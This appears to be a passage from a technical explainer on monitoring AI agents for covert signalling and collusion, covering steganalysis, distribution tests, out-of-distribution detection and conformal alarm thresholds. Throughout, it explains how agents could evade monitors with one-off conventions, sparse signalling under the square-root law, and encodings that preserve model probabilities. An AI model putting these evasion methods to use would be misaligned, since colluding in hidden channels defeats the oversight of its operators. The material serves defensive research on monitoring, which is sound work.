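Likelihood ratios explain the sudden change. If the secret phrase is k, a message that opens with k has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and any other message has a ratio of zero. A monitor that does not know k can average the ratios over all 1,000 possible phrases. Rose and colleagues describe this average likelihood ratio as one way to deal with not knowing which agents are colluding, and it works the same way for not knowing the convention. For a single message, one of the 1,000 ratios is 1,000 and the rest are zero, so the average is always 1, which means the message gives no evidence either way.

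If both messages use the same convention, the monitor multiplies the two ratios for each convention before it takes the average. For two messages that match, one product is 1,000 × 1,000 and the others are zero, so the average is 1,000. For two messages that do not match, every product is zero. If the agents choose a new convention for each message, the monitor averages before it multiplies and gets 1 × 1. Two such messages provide no evidence about whether the agents are signalling, and neither would 100. Agents that never reuse a convention can therefore signal often without becoming easier to detect, as long as they choose conventions independently and evenly.

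The monitor in this example also knew which two messages to compare. A log of 100 honest messages contains 4,950 pairs, each with one chance in 1,000 of matching, so about five pairs will match by chance. The probability of at least one match is over 99%. This is the birthday paradox, which is also why a group of 23 people will probably include two with the same birthday. Replacing two honest messages with signals would raise the expected number of matching pairs from about five to about six, a difference that chance alone easily causes.

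Other evidence can narrow the search. If the agents made two suspicious sales and the monitor looks only at the message just before each one, it has one pair to check and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false match. With ten suspicious sales, there are 45 pairs, and the chance of at least one false match is about 4.4%. How well the monitor can use repetition therefore depends partly on whether it has records of what followed each message.

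More repetition also reduces the need for such clues. The chance that some phrase will open at least three of 100 honest messages is about 14%, but for at least four it is about 0.4%. If the agents used their secret phrase four times in 100 messages, counting opening phrases would usually be enough to flag it. Detectors that compare repeated runs of the same agents also look for regularities that would be rare by chance.

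Real opening phrases are much less evenly distributed. If 30% of honest messages opened with "Hi" and the other 999 phrases split the rest equally, two honest messages would match about 9% of the time. Agents that chose "Hi" as their signal could repeat it often without attracting attention, but the receiver would need a way to tell their signals from honest greetings.

### Adding up weak evidence

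A monitor that knows a convention, or at least which feature might carry it, can combine evidence from many messages. Rose and colleagues note that when messages are independent, the likelihood ratio for the whole set is the product of the individual ratios:

L(x₁, …, xₙ) = L(x₁) × L(x₂) × … × L(xₙ)

In the sign-off example, each report ending with "Regards" multiplies the total by 1.67, and each ending with "Thanks" multiplies it by 0.71. If an agent uses the code in 100 reports, typically 50 end with each sign-off, which brings the total to about 6,000. A monitor that raises an alarm when at least 42 of the 100 reports end with "Regards" has a recall of about 96% and a false-alarm rate below 1%. With a single report, the best recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 1.67%.

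Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the messages are independent. Suppose 30% of honest agents always write "Regards" and the other 70% always write "Thanks". The overall proportions are the same as before, but 100 reports from one agent contain no more information about its honest habits than a single report. A monitor that multiplied the ratios would calculate a probability near 1 that an honest agent who always writes "Regards" was signalling. Recalculating the total after every message also creates more chances for a false alarm, so a threshold that suits a single check may be too low for repeated checks.

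### The square-root law

Agents can limit the accumulating evidence by signalling in only a small share of their messages. The monitor then has to detect a slight excess of "Regards" in a large log. Chance variation in the number of "Regards" grows with the square root of the number of messages, so the number of signals the agents can hide grows at the same rate. The table assumes that the monitor is given the exact share of honest messages that end with "Regards" (30%), that messages are independent, and that half of the signalling messages end with "Regards".

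| Messages in the log | Messages with a signal | Expected extra "Regards" | Typical chance variation | Recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 46 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 46 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 458 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 458 | 98% |

A sender can hide ten times as many signals in a log 100 times as long with the same risk of detection. Researchers call this the square-root law of steganographic capacity. In an example from El-Arsh and colleagues, a sender can hide only twice as many secret bits in an image with four times as many elements if the chance of detection stays the same.

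Ker proves a simple version of the law. The cover consists of n independent bits, and the sender's changes affect about m of them, giving those bits a different probability of being 1. As n grows, a detector that counts the 1s becomes arbitrarily accurate if m grows faster than √n. If m grows more slowly than √n, every detector ends up doing little better than guessing.

The proof of the second part uses relative entropy. Changing a fraction m/n of the bits shifts the probability of a 1 in proportion to m/n, and the relative entropy for each bit is roughly proportional to the square of that shift. The total over n bits is then proportional to n × (m/n)², or m²/n, which shrinks towards zero when m grows more slowly than √n.

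The elements of natural covers depend on one another. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves the law for covers in which each element depends on the one before it, assuming that the sender makes changes independently. Ker reports that the performance of contemporary detectors of messages hidden in images also followed the law in experiments. *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) describes it as a robust rule of thumb for imperfect systems.

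The law does not apply if signals leave the cover distribution unchanged. A longer log then gives the monitor no additional evidence, so hidden capacity grows in proportion to the number of messages. For this case, *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) finds that capacity per channel use equals the entropy of the source, the same upper limit that Ryabko and Ryabko give. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) explains that linear capacity is possible because the sender can write the cover as well as alter it. This fits an agent that composes its own messages better than it fits someone who hides data in an existing photograph.

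The square-root law can also fail when honest behaviour isn't known exactly. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (Che, Bakshi and Jaggi, 2013) studied a sender who tries to hide a message in a channel's noise. The hidden message could grow only with the square root of the number of transmissions when everyone knew the exact noise level, but in direct proportion to that number when everyone knew only a range. Che and colleagues caution against treating the square-root law as universal, since it depends on assumptions about what the sender and the observer can do.

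The same problem could affect the sign-off monitor. If the honest share of "Regards" might be anywhere from 29% to 31%, a rise from 30% to 31% is not evidence of signalling. Agents could cause that rise by using the code in 5% of their messages. In a log of a million messages, that would be 50,000 signals, far more than the table suggests. A longer log would help only if it also reduced the uncertainty about the honest share.

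Ker adds that the square-root law holds only if the sender and receiver share a secret whose length grows at least in proportion to the amount of hidden information. The receiver needs this secret to find signals hidden in randomly chosen places. If the secret is shorter, a detector can eventually succeed. Agents that want to keep sending one-off signals likewise need a supply of unused conventions. When it runs out, they must stop, share new ones or reuse old ones.

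### Testing whole distributions

A monitor that doesn't know which feature might carry a signal could check whether an agent's messages follow the cover distribution at all. Computer scientists have worked out how many messages such a test requires. Let M be the number of possible messages and d the smallest total variation distance that the monitor wants to detect. If it knows the cover distribution exactly, Bhattacharya and Valiant (2015), in *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples*, give the number of messages needed in the worst case, apart from a constant factor, as

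√M / d²

The square root comes from the birthday paradox. If all M possible messages are equally likely, a monitor has to collect about √M messages before repeats become likely. Unusually many repeats suggest that some messages are more common than they should be.

In practice, the monitor has only a sample of honest messages to compare with the suspect ones. If the two samples are the same size, each must contain about

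M^(2/3) / d^(4/3) or √M / d² messages, whichever is larger

The 50-token message in the earlier example had about 34 million possible phrasings. To detect a distance of 0.2, a monitor that knew the exact probability of every phrasing would need about 145,000 messages. A monitor that could only compare samples would need about 890,000 honest messages and as many suspect ones. These figures leave out constant factors, so they show only the rough scale.

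Honest messages are usually easier to collect than suspect ones, and Bhattacharya and Valiant show how far extra honest messages can reduce the number of suspect ones needed. With m₁ honest messages, a monitor needs about M/(√m₁ d²) suspect ones, with a minimum of √M/d². Quadrupling the honest sample therefore halves the suspect sample until it reaches that minimum. With about 34 million honest messages, the example would need 145,000 suspect messages, the same number as for a monitor given the exact cover distribution. Collecting more honest messages would not reduce this number further, apart from constant factors.

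These sample sizes are for tests that may give the wrong answer as often as one time in three. A company that tests 1,000 agents and wants no more than a 1% chance of accusing any honest one needs each test to have a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000. An obvious way to reduce errors is to run the test repeatedly and take a majority vote. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) describes a more efficient test for the case in which the cover distribution is known. Where δ is the permitted chance of error, it needs about

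[√(M log(1/δ)) + log(1/δ)] / d²

messages. For 34 million phrasings, reducing the chance of error from one in 100 to one in 100,000 increases the required sample by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 2.5 for voting. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability*, found similarly efficient tests for comparing two samples and proved that no test can improve on them by more than a constant factor. High confidence is therefore fairly cheap for a monitor that already has enough data.

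Allowing for ordinary changes in honest behaviour takes many more messages. The tests above detect any departure from the reference, so with enough data they might flag an agent whose topics have merely shifted a little. A more tolerant test would flag only large differences. Bhattacharya and Valiant report that for some distributions this takes about M/log M messages, even if the monitor knows the reference exactly and the difference to be detected is very large. With 34 million phrasings, that is almost two million messages, again without constant factors, compared with about 5,800 for the stricter test at a similarly large distance. *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2013) notes the same gap for monitors that have to compare two samples.

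A monitor can reduce the number of possibilities, and so need far fewer messages, by testing a simple feature such as the sign-off instead of the whole message. However, it can then detect only signals that affect that feature. If it tests 1,000 unrelated features, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, about ten of the tests will raise an alarm on honest text.

None of these tests can make up for the lack of repetition in a one-off signal. If one of an agent's N messages carries a signal, the signal changes the agent's overall distribution of messages by at most 1/N. When the cover distribution is known and there are M possible phrasings, detecting a change of 1/N takes about √M × N² messages, but the agent has written only N. If an agent sends one signal in 1,000 messages and there are 34 million possible phrasings, the test would need almost six billion messages. Waiting for more honest messages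 would make the signal an even smaller part of the log.

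## What detectors learn from past transcripts

The calculations so far assumed that the monitor has the probabilities of honest and signalling messages. A real monitor has to estimate them from past transcripts or use a substitute. A supervised classifier learns the traces that known encodings leave in text. An anomaly detector learns what honest agents commonly write and flags messages that are improbable by that standard. A dependence detector looks for links between messages and later outcomes over many runs.

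### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

Linguistic steganalysis is the automated detection of hidden messages in text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu et al., 2026) reviews 60 such methods, all built on neural networks. A developer collects texts labelled as honest or as carrying a hidden message, and a program turns each text into numbers. Some programs measure how well each word follows from the words before it, while others look for odd short phrases or for links between distant parts of a text. Training a classifier adjusts the weights on these numbers until the two groups of texts receive different scores. The classifier then scores new texts with the same weights and flags any that score above a threshold. It does not decode the messages, so it can work without the convention used to hide them.

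Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, describe a simple classifier with 17 inputs. Ten of them measure how predictable a text is to two small language models, and five compare the two models' results. The other two measure whether the text answers its prompt and how similar it is to a paraphrase of itself. The classifier multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds the results to get a total z, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

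score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Dimgba and Williams tested a classifier on 104 answers from two open models, each in an honest version and three coded ones. One encoding constrained the choice of nearly every token and carried about one bit per token. Another swapped a few words for synonyms and carried between one and four bits in total. The third inserted invisible characters, which a separate scan looked for. The classifier was trained on all the encodings, but not on the topics of the test answers. The table shows the results at a threshold meant to flag about 1% of honest answers.

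| Version of the answer | AUROC | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained token choice | 0.99 | 51 of 104 |
| Synonym swaps | 0.73 | 1 of 104 |
| Invisible characters | 1.00 | 104 of 104 |
| Honest | – | 1 of 104 |

The AUROC for synonym swaps is well above chance, but at this threshold the classifier flagged no more synonym-coded answers than honest ones. A lower threshold, chosen to balance false alarms and missed signals, flagged 35 of the 104 honest answers. Dimgba and Williams also trained a separate classifier on synonym swaps alone, but this made little difference (its AUROC was 0.74), so the problem was not too little training on this code. A few swapped words barely changed the 17 measurements, and a one-off signal of one or two bits may change them just as little.

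The number of hidden bits is a poor guide to how visible a code is, however. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FADRW*, trained classifiers on social media conversations in which fewer than 1% of the messages carried hidden text. They report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On Reddit conversations, their method scored 90 out of 100 against arithmetic coding, a published encoding, when the encoding hid about a quarter of a bit per word. The score fell to 74 at 3.3 bits per word and 44 at 4.9 bits. The low-rate messages were probably easier to detect because they chose from only a few of the most likely words, which made the text unusually predictable. No method in the comparison scored above 24 on any of three platforms against adaptive dynamic grouping, an encoding designed to follow a language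 model's own probabilities more closely. Classifiers respond to how much an encoding distorts the text, which doesn't necessarily increase with the amount of information hidden.

Better language models have also made hidden text harder to detect. In *Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted a large language model to detect hidden messages and trained it on examples that matched each test. It classified 92% to 99% of texts correctly when an older neural method had hidden the messages, but only 69% to 84% when a large language model had. Half the texts contained no hidden message, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was about 68% when one test mixed several settings of the large language model method.

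### New encodings and new kinds of text

Each of those classifiers was trained on the encoding it had to detect. Tests that change the encoding between training and use are rarer. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran one in *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*. They trained two language models, Bloomz and Llama, to label sentences as honest or as carrying a hidden message. The sentences were tweets, film reviews or news, and the hidden messages used arithmetic coding, adaptive dynamic grouping or the older Huffman coding. The researchers trained the detectors on one encoding and tested them on the other two, then did the same with the three kinds of text.

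Llama performed almost as well when it moved between arithmetic coding and adaptive dynamic grouping. Its performance fell considerably more when the kind of text changed, partly because some sentences that would be suspicious in a film review are normal in a tweet. It transferred easily between the encodings because both produced texts with nearly the same statistical profile. A detector that has learned one set of traces can recognize them in the output of another encoding, but that is weak evidence that it would detect a code that leaves different traces or none.

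Bai and colleagues also trained a general detector on a mixture of datasets and tested it on news sentences, which it had not been trained on. When messages were hidden with arithmetic coding, it classified 81% of sentences correctly, compared with about 88% for a Llama detector trained on matching news sentences. The gap is modest, although the detectors differed in more than their exposure to news.

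The loss can be larger for image detectors. In *Stego Battlefield*, a 2026 comparison of eight image detectors, the best one had an average F1 of 0.997 (out of 1) on one dataset. *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding* (2026) reports that leading detectors fell to 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, when the test images came from a different dataset than the training images. The two studies used different hiding methods, so these figures do not measure one detector before and after a change. Images also carry hidden data differently from text. Still, an operator can infer little about how a detector will perform on unfamiliar material from a near-perfect score on familiar material.

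Even the scores for text may overstate how well these detectors would work on agents. Yan and colleagues report that researchers usually take honest sentences from a public dataset, then give a language model the opening words of each and have it write a version with a hidden message. Of the 60 methods in the survey, 46 used a collection of tweets from 2009 and 43 used film reviews from 2011. Because only the honest sentences were written by people, a classifier can score well by recognising machine writing.

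Bai and colleagues' general detector caught 76% of film-review sentences made with Discop, an encoding that leaves the language model's probabilities unchanged, and flagged 5% of honest reviews. Discop's output should be statistically identical to ordinary output from the same model, so the detector had almost certainly learned how that model's writing differs from people's. A monitor of software agents could not use this difference, because language models write both the honest messages and the signals.

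A fairer comparison uses honest text from the same model that produced the hidden messages. *STEALTH* (2026) made this comparison for an encoding that preserves the model's probabilities. It trained four text classifiers on labelled examples of that encoding, and all four still had AUROCs within 0.015 of 0.5, the value for random guessing. Theory predicts this result when honest and encoded text have the same distribution.

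### Detectors of unusual text

To estimate what honest agents would write, the developer of an anomaly detector can choose a language model to stand in for them. This model gives each token in a new message a probability based on the tokens before it. A common summary of these probabilities is perplexity. For a message of N tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × sum of ln p(token given the earlier tokens)]

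A perplexity of 100 means the message was as hard to predict, on average, as a series of choices among 100 equally likely tokens. The detector raises an alarm when the perplexity is higher than usual for honest messages.

A simpler detector that stored every past transcript and flagged any new sequence of words would fail, because most long sequences are new. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) searched for sequences in the Pile, a collection of web pages, books, code and other text with 334 billion tokens. The sequences came from Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected, and from the output of Pythia-12B, a language model trained on the Pile. The table gives the share of sequences that appear nowhere in the Pile.

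| Length of sequence | New human text | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 5% | 8% |
| 10 tokens | 98% | 93% |
| 100 tokens | 100% | 99% |

Even a collection of this size contained almost none of the ten-token sequences in new human writing. At a typical point in the human texts, the longest run of tokens ending there that had occurred before was fewer than five tokens long. Models repeat themselves more when their settings favour likely tokens, but with one such setting, 71% of Pythia's ten-token sequences were still new.

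An earlier study, *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), used smaller models and training sets and got a different result when comparing models with people. In held-out Wikipedia text, 6% of word pairs and 31% of word triples were absent from the training text, compared with only 2% to 3% and 17% to 22% in the output of models trained on that text. The models' sequences of more than six words, however, were new more often than the human ones. Pythia showed the opposite pattern, with short sequences that were new more often than people's and long sequences that were new less often. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the larger scale of their model and data may be the reason. Most of the models' long sequences were new in both studies, so an agent that writes a sentence nobody has written before is behaving normally.

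Perplexity avoids this problem, since a model can assign a fairly high probability to a new sentence. But low probability and hidden content are different properties. Suppose a warehouse agent reports that a swan is blocking the loading bay, and a trading agent mentions rain to mean "sell". The swan report may be true, but an anomaly detector would rank it as more suspicious, because few honest reports mention swans and sentences about rain are very common.

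The best test ranks messages by the likelihood ratio, Q(x)/P(x), but an anomaly detector uses only the honest probability, P(x), so it ranks them by 1/P(x). The two rankings agree if signalling agents are equally likely to send every possible message, because Q(x) is then constant. Agents that want to look ordinary would instead choose messages that honest agents often send.

Text that carries a hidden message can even be more predictable than honest text. In Bai and colleagues' data, honest film reviews had an average perplexity of 254. Reviews made with Huffman coding averaged 119, so a detector that flagged high perplexity would have picked out the honest reviews first. A detector that also flagged unusually low perplexity could catch many of the Huffman reviews but would do little against the other two encodings, which averaged 262 and 256.

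Anomaly detection can still catch a signal that fits its context poorly. A remark about rain is common, but odd in the middle of a software licence, and a language model that processes the surrounding text will give it a low probability. The detector would flag the remark as out of place without identifying that it meant "sell", so someone would have to find out why it was there.

### A theorem about unfamiliar data

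Machine-learning researchers study a more general version of this problem, called out-of-distribution detection, in which a program trained on data from known sources must recognise data from new ones. In 2022 Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn to do this in several broad settings. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) develops the theory further.

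Fang and colleagues base their definition of learning on the "probably approximately correct" framework, a standard way to study what algorithms can learn from examples. The algorithm chooses from a fixed set of rules, and it succeeds if, with enough training data, its error comes as close as desired to that of the best rule in the set. The training data contain only known classes, but the algorithm must succeed for every unknown source that the setting allows and for every proportion of unknown data in the test. Fang and colleagues derived a condition that any learnable setting must meet, then showed that some settings violate it.

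The condition fails, for example, when familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. Suppose honest agents use 1,000 opening phrases equally often, and two colluding agents always signal with "Good morning". If one message in ten is a signal, flagging every "Good morning" produces the fewest errors. If only one in 10,000 is a signal, it is better not to flag the phrase, because about ten honest messages open with it for every signal. A learner trained only on honest messages gets the same data in both cases, so it will choose the same rule for both and make more errors than necessary in at least one. The training data would also be the same if the colluding agents had chosen "Dear all" as their signal.

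The theorems do not show that every anomaly detector fails. Fang and colleagues note that some of their conditions may not hold in practice, for example when unfamiliar data looks so different from familiar data that the two never overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, which lets the amount of training data needed depend on the case instead of requiring one amount to be enough for every case.

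Neither escape helps much with a one-off signal written in ordinary words. The signal is designed to overlap with honest messages, and a monitor cannot distinguish it from an identical honest message, however many honest transcripts it trains on. The earlier result about averaging over conventions is stronger than the theorems for this purpose, because it holds even for a monitor given the exact honest distribution.

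### Detectors that link messages to outcomes

A signal that leaves the text looking ordinary may still affect what happens next. Ghanem (2026) proposes a detector for such effects in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*. The agents it monitors belong to different companies and meet on a shared platform, such as a market where suppliers bid for contracts. No company can inspect another's models, so the monitor has only the agents' messages, tool calls and timing, and perhaps not all of those.

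The detector's main measurement assumes no particular encoding. Let X be a summary of what an agent wrote in one round and Y an outcome, such as which supplier won. The detector estimates their mutual information over repeated runs:

I(X;Y) = sum over x and y of p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The mutual information between X and Y is zero if they are independent, and it rises as one better predicts the other. Ghanem illustrates the idea with a reviewer who signals by choosing whether to open a review with a strength or a weakness of the submission. Both statements are true, and either opening is normal.

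Suppose a log contains 40 such reviews, 20 with each opening. A second reviewer gives a high score after 18 of the 20 that open with a strength and after 2 of the 20 that open with a weakness. The mutual information between opening and score is then about 0.53 bits, out of a possible 1. Without knowing what the openings were supposed to mean, the monitor can use a permutation test to check whether chance could produce a link this strong. If it shuffled the second reviewer's scores among the 40 reviews many times, an average of about 10 high scores would follow a strength, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The observed 18 is five standard deviations above that average.

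Real messages vary too much for simple counting, so Ghanem uses a neural network to estimate mutual information. These estimates can be biased and unstable with few runs. A permutation test shuffles which agent goes with which outcome, because honest agents in the same role should be interchangeable. Three more measurements cover unusual wording, message timing and tool-call patterns. A classifier combines all five into one score, and Ghanem uses scores from honest control runs to set the alarm threshold. The classifier does learn from labelled examples of collusion, but their encodings differ from those in the test.

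A link between messages and outcomes can have an innocent cause. If a submission is good, an honest reviewer may open with a strength and the next reviewer may score it highly. Ghanem assumes that mutual information is close to zero without collusion, which would be wrong in this case. The honest control runs can partly correct for this by showing how strong the link is without collusion, if they use similar submissions.

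The method also depends on agents keeping a convention for a while. If a log has only one review and one score, the estimated mutual information is zero whatever the review says. If the reviewers agreed on a new random rule before each review, high scores would follow an opening strength about half the time. The log would show no link between openings and scores, even after forty perfectly understood signals. Ghanem plans to test the detector against agents that keep revising their encoding to lower the detector's score. These agents still use each version for a batch of runs, so the test doesn't cover one-off signals.

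Longer records can help when agents reuse a convention only occasionally. An estimate that restarts each session discards any weak evidence from earlier ones. Ghanem suggests joining each agent's records across sessions, which requires the platform to give agents stable identities.

Nobody yet knows how well the detector works. Ghanem's paper sets out experiments on procurement, peer review and code review, but its performance figures are placeholders that show what results might look like. For now, the paper establishes only a design and reasons to expect the detector to have limits.

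### What past transcripts can teach

Past transcripts can help detect new conventions when agents hide them badly. Two agents may use a fresh secret key for every message, but if their encoding makes text unnaturally predictable, it will do so with any key. A classifier trained to recognize this trace can flag the message even if the key is new. A scan for invisible characters works for the same reason. But the message must be long enough for the trace to show. Bai and colleagues' detectors found all the hidden-message sentences of more than 70 tokens but fewer than 80% of those under ten tokens, and many one-off signals could fit in a sentence that short.

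A monitor can also learn from past transcripts which conventions agents tend to favour, such as the ten opening phrases in the earlier example that seem natural as signals. If copies of a model often choose "sunrise" as a code word, the monitor can watch for it even between agents that have never used it before.

Collusion may keep occurring in the same circumstances even after its codes change. Suppose a company's log contains 100,000 episodes, of which 20 involved collusion. Ten of those 20 were among the 1,000 episodes in which the same few suppliers bid against one another repeatedly. A monitor that flagged all 1,000 would have a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of about 1% without reading any messages. This is consistent with the limit on unknown conventions, which compares signals with honest messages in the same situation, because the monitor gains by comparing different situations.

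This argument rests on probability, not an experiment, and its drawback is that only 1% of the alarms in the example would be real. They could justify a closer look at these auctions but not an accusation against any supplier. A language model judging a transcript could take the same circumstances into account. The pattern would also reflect where investigators had looked before. If they had mostly audited repeated auctions, they would have found most of their collusion there, and a monitor trained on their findings would keep directing them to repeated auctions.

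## What an alarm threshold guarantees

Each of these detectors scores a message or episode, and the operator has to decide how high a score should raise an alarm. The operator can't tell how often a threshold of 0.9 will raise false alarms without knowing how honest episodes score. Conformal calibration is a simple way to choose a threshold with a limit on the false-alarm rate. Ghanem uses it for the collusion detector described above, with limits of 1% and 0.1%.

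### Setting the threshold

Let α be the highest false-alarm rate that the operator will accept. The operator then takes four steps:

1. Collect m honest episodes that the monitor did not train on, and score them.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the score in position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up.
4. Flag any new episode that scores above the threshold.

With 199 honest episodes and α at 5%, the threshold is the 190th-lowest score, because 0.95 × 200 = 190. If a new episode is also honest, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all the scores are ranked together. The monitor flags the episode only if its score is in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%.

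This argument holds only if the old and new episodes are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines this to mean that the data are equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws from a fixed collection of transcripts. The argument makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the scores.

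When α(m + 1) is not a whole number, rounding makes the average false-alarm rate slightly lower than α. Tied scores can lower it further. If α(m + 1) is less than 1, the position in step 3 is m + 1, but there are only m scores, so the guarantee holds only if the monitor flags nothing. A limit of 1% therefore requires at least 99 honest episodes, and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999. With exactly 999 episodes at that limit, the threshold is the highest honest score.

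The same ranking gives each new episode a conformal p-value. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, calculate it as

p = (1 + number of calibration episodes that look at least as suspicious) / (m + 1)

An episode that scores higher than all 999 calibration episodes has a p-value of 1/1,000. No episode can have a lower one, however strange it is.

### Variation around the average

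The limit on false alarms holds on average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have collected, so the rate for any one set can exceed it. With 999 episodes and a limit of 0.1%, the true false-alarm rate will be more than twice the limit if none of the 999 comes from the most suspicious-looking 0.2% of honest episodes. The probability of this is 0.998^999, or about 13.5%. With 9,999 episodes, the probability that the rate is more than twice the limit falls to about 0.5%. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, though these can reduce recall.

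The limit is also an average over kinds of episode. Suppose 5% of honest episodes are negotiations and the rest are routine reports. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% could flag 20% of the negotiations and none of the reports. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes how to address this by calibrating a separate threshold for each kind. A limit of 0.1% then requires 999 episodes of each kind.

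The calibration episodes may also contain signals that nobody noticed. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that this usually makes the monitor raise too few alarms, because the signals tend to have high scores, which push up the threshold. With 999 episodes and a limit of 0.1%, one unnoticed signal can set the threshold by itself. False alarms then become rarer, but the monitor will miss every later signal with the same score or a lower one.

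### When honest behaviour changes

Exchangeability fails if agents start a new task, the operator rewords their instructions or a different model replaces the old one. Xie (2026, *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*) warns that deployed systems may behave differently after a model update. When Mohsin and Rahman (2026, *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*) moved collusion monitors between two tasks, thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate gave rates of 2.5% and 4.0%.

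If the total variation distance between old and new honest episodes is d, the average false-alarm rate can rise to at most α + d. This bound is weak for a strict threshold, because a distance of only 0.02 could raise the rate from 0.1% to 2.1%.

The operator can recalibrate on new honest episodes. This requires no examples of collusion, but the operator must be confident that the new episodes are honest. The operator can also give recent episodes more weight. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest, for example, reducing an episode's weight by 1% each time a new one arrives. The weights of all past episodes then add up to at most 99, compared with 1 for the new episode. Since the new episode always has at least 1% of the total weight, no threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1% unless the monitor flags nothing. Stricter limits therefore force the monitor to adapt more slowly. A limit of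 0.1%, for example, requires the weights to shrink by no more than about 0.1% per episode, so it takes almost 700 new episodes for an episode to lose half its weight.

### No promise about signals

Conformal calibration keeps the false-alarm rate on honest traffic at or below α, but it does not guarantee any level of recall. An operator could calibrate a monitor that gives every episode a random score, and its recall would also be at most α. Even a well-designed monitor does no better on average against one-off signals if the distribution of signals, averaged over possible conventions, matches the cover distribution.

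Low recall is an especially serious problem when signals are rare. Suppose a log contains a million messages, ten of which carry signals, and the monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms, regardless of its recall.

| Recall | Signals caught, on average | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | about 1 in 100 |
| 50% | 5 | about 1 in 200 |
| 10% | 1 | about 1 in 1,000 |
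| 0.1% | 0.01 | about 1 in 100,000 |

In the last row, recall equals the false-alarm rate. On average, the operator would have to investigate about 100,000 alarms, from 100 such logs, to find one signal. An investigator who read the right message might still not recognise it, because a remark about rain still looks ordinary on a second reading. The investigator would need other evidence, such as the receiver's next action or the agents' instructions.

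An operator may prefer to limit the share of alarms that are false, known as the false discovery rate. Bates and colleagues prove that a standard method for this, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, works with conformal p-values. If the procedure is to flag ten messages out of a million while keeping the expected share of false alarms to at most half, each of the ten must have a p-value of at most five in a million. That is possible only with at least 199,999 calibration messages, and the signals would have to look more suspicious than practically all of them.

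### Checking a running stream

A company that continuously monitors its agents is testing them repeatedly. If it runs a fresh test with a 1% false-alarm rate every day, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63% after 100 days and 97% after a year. Adding each day's messages to one growing total doesn't solve the problem. Rose and colleagues point out that chance will eventually carry the total past a fixed threshold. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about this problem to 1940, when William Feller saw researchers of extra-sensory perception collecting data until they got a significant result.

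Pooling conformal p-values can also inflate false alarms when the messages share a calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new message looks slightly too suspicious. Bates and colleagues studied Fisher's test, a common method of combining p-values, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. When a large batch had three times as many messages as the calibration set, the actual rate was 20.5%.

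An e-process avoids the problem of repeated checks. It is a running evidence score that starts at 1. If all the messages are honest, the score averages at most 1 whenever the monitor stops, even if the monitor uses the score to decide when to stop. The score can be built by multiplying it after each message by a factor that averages at most 1 for honest messages, given everything that came before. Ramdas and colleagues compare the score to the money of a gambler who bets that the agents are not honest. If the agents are honest, no betting strategy makes a profit on average.

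Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits how often such a gambler gets lucky:

probability that the score ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

Honest messages have at most a 1% chance of ever taking the score to 100, however long the stream runs and however often the operator checks it. If the chance were 2%, a monitor that stopped when the score reached 100 would have an average score of at least 0.02 × 100, or 2, but the average cannot exceed 1. The same argument rules out any chance above 1%.

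The running product of likelihood ratios for the sign-off code is a simple e-process. The average factor for an honest report is 0.3 × 1.67 + 0.7 × 0.71, which equals 1 before rounding. An agent that uses the code in every report typically needs 50 to 60 reports to reach a score of 100. The threshold can be lower if the operator agrees to stop after a fixed number of messages, as *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows, but monitoring past that point may break the guarantee.

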